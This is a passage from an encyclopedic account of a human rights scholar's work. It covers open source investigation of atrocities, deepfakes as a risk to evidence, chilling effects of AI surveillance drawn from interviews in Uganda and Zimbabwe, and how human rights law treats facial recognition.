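He also wrote the fourteenth chapter with Fred Abrahams. They call open source information one piece of a puzzle and say that an investigation may be incomplete without it, but may be biased if it relies on it too much. The editors make a similar point in the introduction about a video of Cameroonian soldiers killing civilians. The footage is highly compelling, but they still think investigators need to talk to witnesses and visit the site to be sure of their findings.

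Emma Irving, a specialist in international criminal law, reviewed the book in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in December 2020, calling it "essential reading" for anyone interested in the field. She most admired how it combined practical and academic writing, with a lesson on search terms alongside a theory of how human rights organisations establish facts. She also liked its attention to the people involved, especially in Koenig's chapter, which tells the history of open source evidence in court through practitioners' stories.

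Irving thought a lawyer might want more legal discussion like that in Lindsay Freeman's chapter on the International Criminal Court, but she attributed this to the book's breadth and did not consider it a weakness. She also expected the practical chapters to become outdated quickly, because they depend on online tools that come and go, but she expected the theory and guiding principles to last longer.

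### Which abuses leave a trace online

Advocates of open source investigation often call it democratic, because anyone with a phone can record an abuse and investigators no longer depend on established organisations' contacts. In *Open Source Information's Blind Spots*, McDermott, Koenig and Murray (2021) accept that it has this potential but warn of bias at two stages of a criminal investigation. When investigators gather material, they are likely to miss certain crimes, regions and groups of people. When they analyse it, their own assumptions and their software can affect what they consider relevant and how they interpret it.

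Murray and his co-authors gave figures for the first problem in their 2022 article. At the end of 2019, 46.4% of the world's population had no internet access. Women in low- and middle-income countries were 15% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Governments can also cut people off, as Ethiopia did for 23 days in 2020 after the murder of a well-known musician. Search engines then rank the material that does get online, and an investigator may never see results on the tenth page.

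Some crimes are also more likely to be filmed than others. An air strike is loud and happens in the open, while torture usually happens in a cell where the prisoner has no phone. An investigation that starts from videos may therefore find many air strikes and little torture, even if torture is common.

Sexual violence is a less clear case. Koenig and a co-author have argued that evidence of it is often online but that investigators do not look for it, and one person who had worked on Syria said that mass rapes quickly led to a lot of online discussion. If they are right, better searching would fix part of the bias, but not the part that affects people who are offline.

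Amnesty International's *Part One*, a guide to bias for open source researchers, quotes the warning that rushing to adopt these methods "may inadvertently silence some of the most marginalized populations".

### What UN investigators told Murray

For the 2022 article, Murray, McDermott and Koenig drew on a review of reports and other sources and on 23 interviews with UN human rights investigators, conducted from 2018 on. They also interviewed three investigators from large non-governmental organisations for comparison. The interviewees had worked on Syria, Myanmar, Yemen, North Korea and elsewhere.

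The interviewees were "extremely positive" about the method overall, and nearly all found it useful for planning an investigation. This is weak evidence of what UN staff in general think. According to the record of the interview data that McDermott and Murray deposited, the researchers chose people for their expertise in the field, and some were existing contacts or were recommended by other interviewees. This selection also makes their criticism more telling, because it came from people who wanted the method to work.

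The main complaint was a lack of staff and money. One mission had so much social media material and so few people that a translator became its investigator. A regional office received two days of training in satellite imagery and then hired an intern, because it could not afford to pay anyone. Several missions relied on student units like the one Murray founded at Essex. One investigator said of the analysis, "we basically don't have time to do this". Murray and his co-authors doubted that this arrangement could last, because university units have no guaranteed funding.

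Interviewees also worried about how videos affect witnesses. In camps for displaced people, a controversial video "would go around the camps very quickly", and some witnesses then wanted to talk about the video instead of what they had seen themselves. This weakens the usual safeguard of checking footage against testimony, because the two may no longer be independent.

Most interviewees saw open source material as a source of leads or as support for other evidence. But two recent UN inquiries, both with specialists on staff, had accepted that verified material could be direct evidence. Open source material can be hard to dispute when it comes from the accused government. During the war in Sri Lanka in 2009, the government said that far fewer than 100,000 people were trapped in an area it had sealed off, but its own defence ministry released drone footage of the shelters there, which let investigators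 confirm the higher estimate.

Kashmir was more difficult because India kept UN investigators out. In 2018 the UN human rights office therefore published its first report based almost entirely on open sources. Indian officials dismissed it as "largely unverified", which shows that a government can deny investigators access and then fault them for not having been there.

Practice was uneven when the study ended. Four of eight investigation reports to the UN Human Rights Council in late 2021 explicitly mentioned open sources. In 2020, the UN human rights office and Koenig's centre had published the Berkeley Protocol, which sets minimum standards for collecting, analysing and preserving online material. Before then, investigators largely had to make up their own procedures.

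### Judges, deepfakes and the second edition

The Berkeley Protocol is for people who collect evidence, but judges have to assess that evidence, often without training in techniques such as matching a hillside to a satellite image. Çali, Finnerty and colleagues (2024) wrote a guide for judges to the most common techniques. Queen Mary was one of the contributing institutions, along with Essex, Swansea, Berkeley and several others, and Murray spoke for it in Solicitors Journal's *Pioneering guide helps judges to navigate digital open source evidence*. His own share in the guide is hard to separate out. The guide provides some of the legal guidance that Irving had found lacking in *Digital Witness*.

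The second edition of *Digital Witness* was due in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London, but may not be out yet. Swansea University's repository gives a publication date of 18 May for one chapter but no ISBN or page numbers, and in June a German bookseller still listed only the first edition.

In a new chapter, *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, McDermott Rees and Hausknecht (2026) report on interviews with international judges and a mock jury trial. (McDermott Rees published the earlier articles as Yvonne McDermott.) Both judges and jurors knew that open source evidence has limits and wanted other evidence to support it. They also cared about who had supplied it and whether that person might be biased. They considered expert testimony crucial, but who counts as an expert in such a young field remains unsettled.

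It is still unclear what the new edition will add on AI-generated images, which no chapter title in the first edition mentions. In 2022 Murray and his co-authors thought the biggest danger of deepfakes (realistic fakes made with machine learning) was that investigators and courts would reject real footage for fear of being fooled. McDermott Rees and Koenig give an example from Pennsylvania, where police arrested a mother in 2021 for allegedly faking videos of her daughter's cheerleading rivals, but the videos turned out to be real.

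Fakes have become much better and cheaper to make since 2022, so the danger of relying on one has grown. Malachy Browne, who co-founded the visual investigations team at *The New York Times*, expects checking pictures and sound to become "extremely challenging" (Reuters Institute's *New York Times’s Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*). The older checks still have some value, because a fake has to match the real streets, the position of the sun and other people's footage. They are weakest when there is only one video and no witness, as is often the case in places investigators cannot enter.

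## Queen Mary and the fellowship on AI and democratic society

In *Face up to freedom*, an article for *The Engineer* about live facial recognition, Murray warned that surveillance can discourage people from looking for new ideas or challenging the status quo. In October 2020 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, announced a Future Leaders Fellowship that would let him test this prediction. According to the University of Essex, the award was worth over £1 million for an initial four years.

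In an interview with Queen Mary University of London, Murray describes two questions. One is how human rights law can guide the regulation of new technology, particularly before anyone uses it. The other is how AI will affect individuals and society if states watch everyone and use the results to make decisions about them. He thinks the questions belong together because regulating a technology well requires knowing both its uses and its harms.

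He had already published with four of his five mentors: McGregor and Fussey at Essex, Koenig at Berkeley, and Ashley Deeks, a specialist in national security law at the University of Virginia. The fifth, Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was then vice-chair of the UN Human Rights Committee.

### The move to Queen Mary

Murray moved to Queen Mary by the first half of 2023. *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) lists him there, while *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023), published in July, still lists him at Essex. Murray and his colleagues last checked the July article's online sources in April 2022, so the Essex address probably dates from when they wrote it.

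By September 2023 he was a Senior Lecturer at Queen Mary University of London and a Fellow of its Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences, according to the university's *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. He was still a Senior Lecturer in early 2024 and has since become a Reader, the rank below professor.

Murray's biographies give different dates for the fellowship. The one printed with his *GCHQ's ethical approach to AI* (2021) says it began in January 2020, which cannot be right, because UKRI had not yet announced the award. His Queen Mary University of London profile gives 2021–2026 in one place and seven years ending in January 2029 in another. An earlier biography gives four years ending in January 2026. Both January end dates imply a start in January 2022, which is the most likely date. A later biography says the fellowship, extended to seven years,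 is worth £2 million.

### How a chilling effect is supposed to work

A chilling effect is a change in behaviour, such as self-censorship, caused by surveillance or the fear of it. The term comes from American court cases of the McCarthy era, and Stevens and colleagues note that it still has no agreed definition. Some chilling effects are useful, as when defamation law makes a newspaper check its facts. Murray is concerned with people who stop doing things they have a right to do.

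Suppose a student who is curious about a radical environmental group reads that the police can search footage of a march for faces. Even if she doesn't expect to be arrested, wanting to avoid the state's attention may be enough to change her behavior. She also doesn't know what the software flags as suspicious, so she avoids anything that might look odd, stays away from the march and stops following the group online.

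AI adds to the pressure because the data may feed into other decisions about her. Murray's examples are whether the police stop someone, a bank offers a mortgage or a patient qualifies for treatment. A person who fears those decisions has a reason to look ordinary all the time, not only at protests.

The next step affects the student's identity, because she never hears the group's arguments and so never forms her own view of them, even if she would have rejected them. The last step is political. The group loses a possible recruit, and nobody else hears what she would have said. If enough people behave like this, opinion drifts towards the mainstream and opposition weakens, without any single event that a court or a newspaper could point to.

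Some people who sell surveillance expect it to change behaviour and welcome this. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) quotes Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, who said that "citizens will be on their best behavior" under constant recording. His remark shows what he hopes for, but it isn't evidence that surveillance has this effect.

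The early steps are easier to study than the later ones, because people can describe what they stopped doing. Even these are difficult to prove, since a claimant has to show that she would have gone to the march and that surveillance was the reason she didn't. The US Supreme Court dismissed such claims as "subjective" in 1972 and "too speculative" in 2013. Murray and colleagues quote the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that anyone can claim to have been deterred if courts accept people's word for it, but almost nobody can supply independent evidence if courts demand it.

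### The interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Murray and colleagues conducted 44 interviews, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, with people who had experienced direct government surveillance or strongly suspected it. All of them were trying to hold their governments to account, as opposition politicians, human rights defenders, civil society leaders or journalists. The researchers asked about specific experiences and their consequences, then looked for themes across the transcripts.

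Self-censorship was one of the clearest themes. An artist in Zimbabwe had turned down well-paid work for fear of a clash with the authorities. A Ugandan who used to speak bluntly on television said "now I have to talk in parables", because nervous station owners had asked for a milder tone. One well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of their tweets came from people in government, business and civil society who were afraid to post the material themselves.

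People also avoided anyone they thought the state was watching. Interviewees in Uganda mentioned this particularly often, and one said that even embassies kept contact to a minimum.

The third theme was trust. Activists suspected friends and colleagues of being informers but could rarely prove or disprove it. One Zimbabwean group gave up on big demonstrations and held small ones among trusted friends. This protected the organisers, but a movement can hardly attract mass support if it admits only people its members already trust.

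The article by Stevens and colleagues covers only Zimbabwe and describes in more detail how surveillance works there. Because labour is cheap, the state combines digital monitoring with human agents, who can simply join encrypted chat groups. The phrase in the article's title about seeing shadows everywhere also appears in the two-country article. The two articles therefore share at least some of their interviews and do not independently confirm each other.

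### What the interviews can and cannot show

The interviews are good evidence of how a chilling effect works. Earlier researchers had measured changes in Google searches and Wikipedia reading after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. Page views can show that people read less about a sensitive subject, but they would not capture self-censorship like that of the man who still goes on television but speaks in parables.

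The study cannot show how common the effect is, because the researchers selected people who were already under surveillance or believed they were, had no comparison group, and deliberately gave no figures for how many people reported each effect. The sample could overstate the effect, because activists have more to fear than most citizens, or understate it, because anyone whom surveillance had driven out of politics altogether would probably not have been included.

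Murray and colleagues argue that a pattern shared by 44 people amounts to more than individuals' own assertions. The pattern does make invention unlikely, but the evidence still consists of people's own accounts. The interviewees also had similar roles in both countries, so their similar experiences are less surprising than the researchers suggest.

The interviews also cannot separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of what may follow it. In Zimbabwe the state detains, tortures and abducts its opponents, and interviewees said they feared this. The same cameras might have a much smaller effect in a country where the police do none of these things. Murray and his co-authors accept that the degree of chilling in less authoritarian countries is unclear. They point to British research on protests against fracking, where landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew their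 support after the police contacted them. This suggests that people avoid association with protesters in Britain too, though being contacted by the police is much more direct than being watched by a camera.

The findings are even harder to apply to AI, because most interviewees faced a mixture of physical and digital surveillance, and Murray and his co-authors thought it untenable to separate the effects of one technique. The findings on self-censorship and avoiding contact should transfer better than those on loss of trust. People can censor themselves for software as well as for a human listener, and they may avoid each other if they think a program is mapping their contacts. The loss of trust came largely from suspected informers, and a facial recognition camera doesn't give people a reason to suspect their friends.

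Studies like Jon Penney's research on Wikipedia provide better evidence about whole populations. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, he reports "clear and compelling evidence" of chilling effects on tens of millions of people. His method has the opposite weakness, since it can detect a change in what a population reads but not how that change affected anyone's opinions.

Nathan Stephens Griffin, who studied British environmental activists targeted by undercover police, prefers "derailing" to "chilling" because the activists lost time and opportunities but did not stop. Stevens and colleagues also mention people who reacted to Snowden's revelations with defiance. They conclude that chilling is a matter of degree and that researchers should not expect people to be either silent or unaffected. This view fits the interviews but makes the theory harder to test, because almost any change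 in behaviour can be taken as evidence for it.

Murray has far more material than these articles contain. He explains in *The impact of artificial intelligence on individual development* that he had done about 150 interviews by 2024, in Britain, the United States, Uganda and Zimbabwe, and planned another 150. The interviewees include politicians, sex workers, British environmental protesters and people affected by the Pegasus phone spyware. The British and American interviews matter most for his argument, because they could show how much of the effect remains when people have less to fear from the state.

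### From the interviews to the law

A court applying the three-part test has to weigh what the state gains from surveillance against the harm to people's rights. Murray and colleagues think this weighing favours the state. Judges often accept what intelligence agencies say about the value of their methods, partly because the details are legitimately secret. The agencies can also describe operations that succeeded, but the harm is hard to show when it consists of protests that never took place.

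Courts also tend to consider one right at a time, usually privacy, and the harm to one person. A one-second face scan does little harm to the person scanned. If a judge weighs each scan separately, the state may win every time, even if the scans together make people afraid to demonstrate. Murray and his co-authors therefore want human rights analysis to include effects on society, and to treat freedom of expression and assembly as seriously as privacy. They say the "necessity" calculation "must adapt", but they leave open how a court should measure harm to society.

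In a 2023 article in the *Modern Law Review*, Murray applied the argument to retrospective facial recognition, software that searches stored images or footage for a face. In the title, he calls the technology a "step change" that requires human rights law to evolve. The government's factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes it in more ordinary terms, as a tool that helps officers investigating an incident to identify suspects or people who are missing or dead.

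Both descriptions can be accurate. An officer who checks a picture of a burglar against a database of police photographs is doing roughly what officers once did with an album. But a force that could search months of stored footage from many cameras could reconstruct where someone had been and whom they had met. People can sometimes avoid a live camera by taking another street, but they cannot avoid a search that the police decide to make a year later.

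In his 2024 article, Murray wrote that live and retrospective facial recognition together make it possible to "monitor, track and profile" large parts of the population. He cited a 330% rise in facial recognition searches of the Police National Database, which holds around 20 million images, including many of people the police never charged. The rise shows that police are searching more often, but it is weaker evidence for his fear of tracking, because these were searches for suspects in a collection of police images.

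He also wrote that Britain had "no legal framework" for police facial recognition and that the police had complete discretion. This was too strong, since the Court of Appeal had already applied the European Convention to South Wales Police's use of it in *Bridges*. He was right that no statute dealt specifically with the technology.

In *Regulating use by law enforcement authorities of live facial recognition technology*, Asress Gikay opposes calls for a complete ban and recommends adjusting the existing law instead of sweeping change. He wants national rules on watchlists, and limits on where, when and in what circumstances police may use the cameras. Murray has not called for a ban in these works and would presumably welcome such rules, but the two differ over whether better rules are enough. Under Gikay's approach, a force would still assess the proportionality of each deployment separately,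 whereas Murray worries about harm that builds up across deployments.

The High Court's April 2026 ruling on the Met's policy did not address that worry, because it concerned only whether the policy was lawful. According to New Law Journal, the ruling covered expression and assembly as well as privacy, so the claimants had at least raised the rights that Murray emphasises.

### Flourishing and identity

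In the title of a 2024 article in the *Netherlands Quarterly of Human Rights*, Murray asked whether facial recognition meant "the end of human rights as we know them". The same year he turned to philosophy for a way to describe the long-term harm linked to chilling effects. Niclas Rautenberg and Murray (2024) argue in *Making Tangible the Long-Term Harm Linked to the Chilling Effects* that human rights law "cannot effectively conceptualize" harm that accumulates slowly, and so cannot accurately weigh the harms and benefits of AI.

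They compare three accounts of human flourishing, or what it is for a life to go well. Aristotelian naturalism starts from what is good for human beings, given the kind of creature they are. The life-satisfaction approach is based on how content people are with their lives. The capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, is concerned with what people are really able to do and be.

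Rautenberg and Murray prefer the third, the capabilities approach, and chilling effects show why it is attractive. Someone who has stopped going to meetings and lost interest in politics may be satisfied, so a satisfaction survey would show no harm. Under the capabilities approach, she has still lost something if she could no longer take part safely. The approach also doesn't require a court to decide that political activity is part of every good life, only that people should be able to choose it.

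They acknowledge that this would be difficult to put into practice. A judge would need to know which capabilities count, how much a particular system reduces them, and how to compare the loss with a number of arrests. Governments could also use the same reasoning to ask courts to weigh slow and diffuse benefits, such as a general feeling of safety, against similar harms to democracy.

Murray and R. Matar wrote about identity in a 2025 article in the *Human Rights Law Review*. The article, listed among his publications by Queen Mary University of London, is about "re-thinking" how international human rights law approaches identity in light of surveillance and AI, according to its title. In Murray's theory, identity links a person's private caution to the state of politics, and this part of the theory has the least direct evidence. The participants in the 2023 study were mostly committed activists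 whose political views were already formed. They could describe how surveillance had changed their behaviour, but their accounts are weak evidence of how it affects someone still working out what to believe.

### Has Murray changed his mind?

In 2019, McGregor, Murray and Ng's article on algorithmic accountability presented existing human rights law as a workable framework for governing algorithms. Five years later, Murray wrote that the same law could not describe one of the main harms, a position in tension with the earlier article.

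Murray's later work is mostly about harm to a society in which perhaps no individual has much to complain about, whereas the 2019 framework suits harms with identifiable victims, such as a customer wrongly refused a loan.

Both questions involve the necessity test. An agency that followed the 2019 framework would still have to decide whether its system was necessary, and if the test leaves out the largest harm, the agency could follow every step and still approve a system it should have rejected. The later work therefore gives some reason to be less confident in the earlier article's framework, at least for mass surveillance.

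Murray and Fussey were already calling for a rethink of the law on bulk monitoring in 2019, and when the University of Essex announced the fellowship, Murray said he intended to "re-imagine the human rights framework". His method resembles the one in his book on armed groups, where he kept the treaties and argued for reading them in light of new conditions. He now keeps the rights and wants courts to take a wider view of what harms them. Both arguments face a similar objection, that judges can stretch an old test only so far before they are making new law.

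### Deciding whether to use AI at all

Murray wants states to do this weighing before they deploy a system. He set out the idea in a short 2020 article on using human rights law to inform states' decisions to deploy AI, published in *AJIL Unbound*, the online companion to the *American Journal of International Law*. Murray and colleagues later added that police and other agencies should include possible chilling effects in any assessment they make beforehand.

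A police force considering retrospective facial recognition would have to write down what the system is for, what evidence there is that it works, and whether a less intrusive method would do. It would also have to ask who might stay away from meetings or protests because of it. The Met had skipped much of this work before its trials of live facial recognition. Timing matters because a force that has already bought the software and trained its officers has a strong reason to find it necessary.

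Evidence is again the weak point, because nobody can interview people deterred by a system that has not yet been deployed. The agency therefore has to rely on research from elsewhere. The unpublished interviews would be of practical use here if they show which features of surveillance frighten people most.

Murray's interest in military AI predates the fellowship. In 2018 he, Deeks and Noam Lubell published an article on machine learning and states' use of force. In 2024 he wrote in the *Saint Louis University Law Journal* about adapting a framework based on human rights to help armed forces make decisions about AI. The framework needs adapting because humanitarian law permits some things, such as killing enemy fighters, that human rights law would normally forbid. An army would have to consider both whether a system is lawful in battle and how it affects civilians whose data it collects.

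According to Queen Mary University of London, Murray helped develop the UN's model protocol for law enforcement officials on peaceful protests and co-wrote its annex on digital technologies. The annex covers uses that comply with human rights and help protests take place, which implies that the police are there to make protest possible. Unlike a treaty, a model protocol does not bind states, and its effect depends on whether police forces adopt it.

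Murray also publishes a weekly newsletter on AI and human rights.
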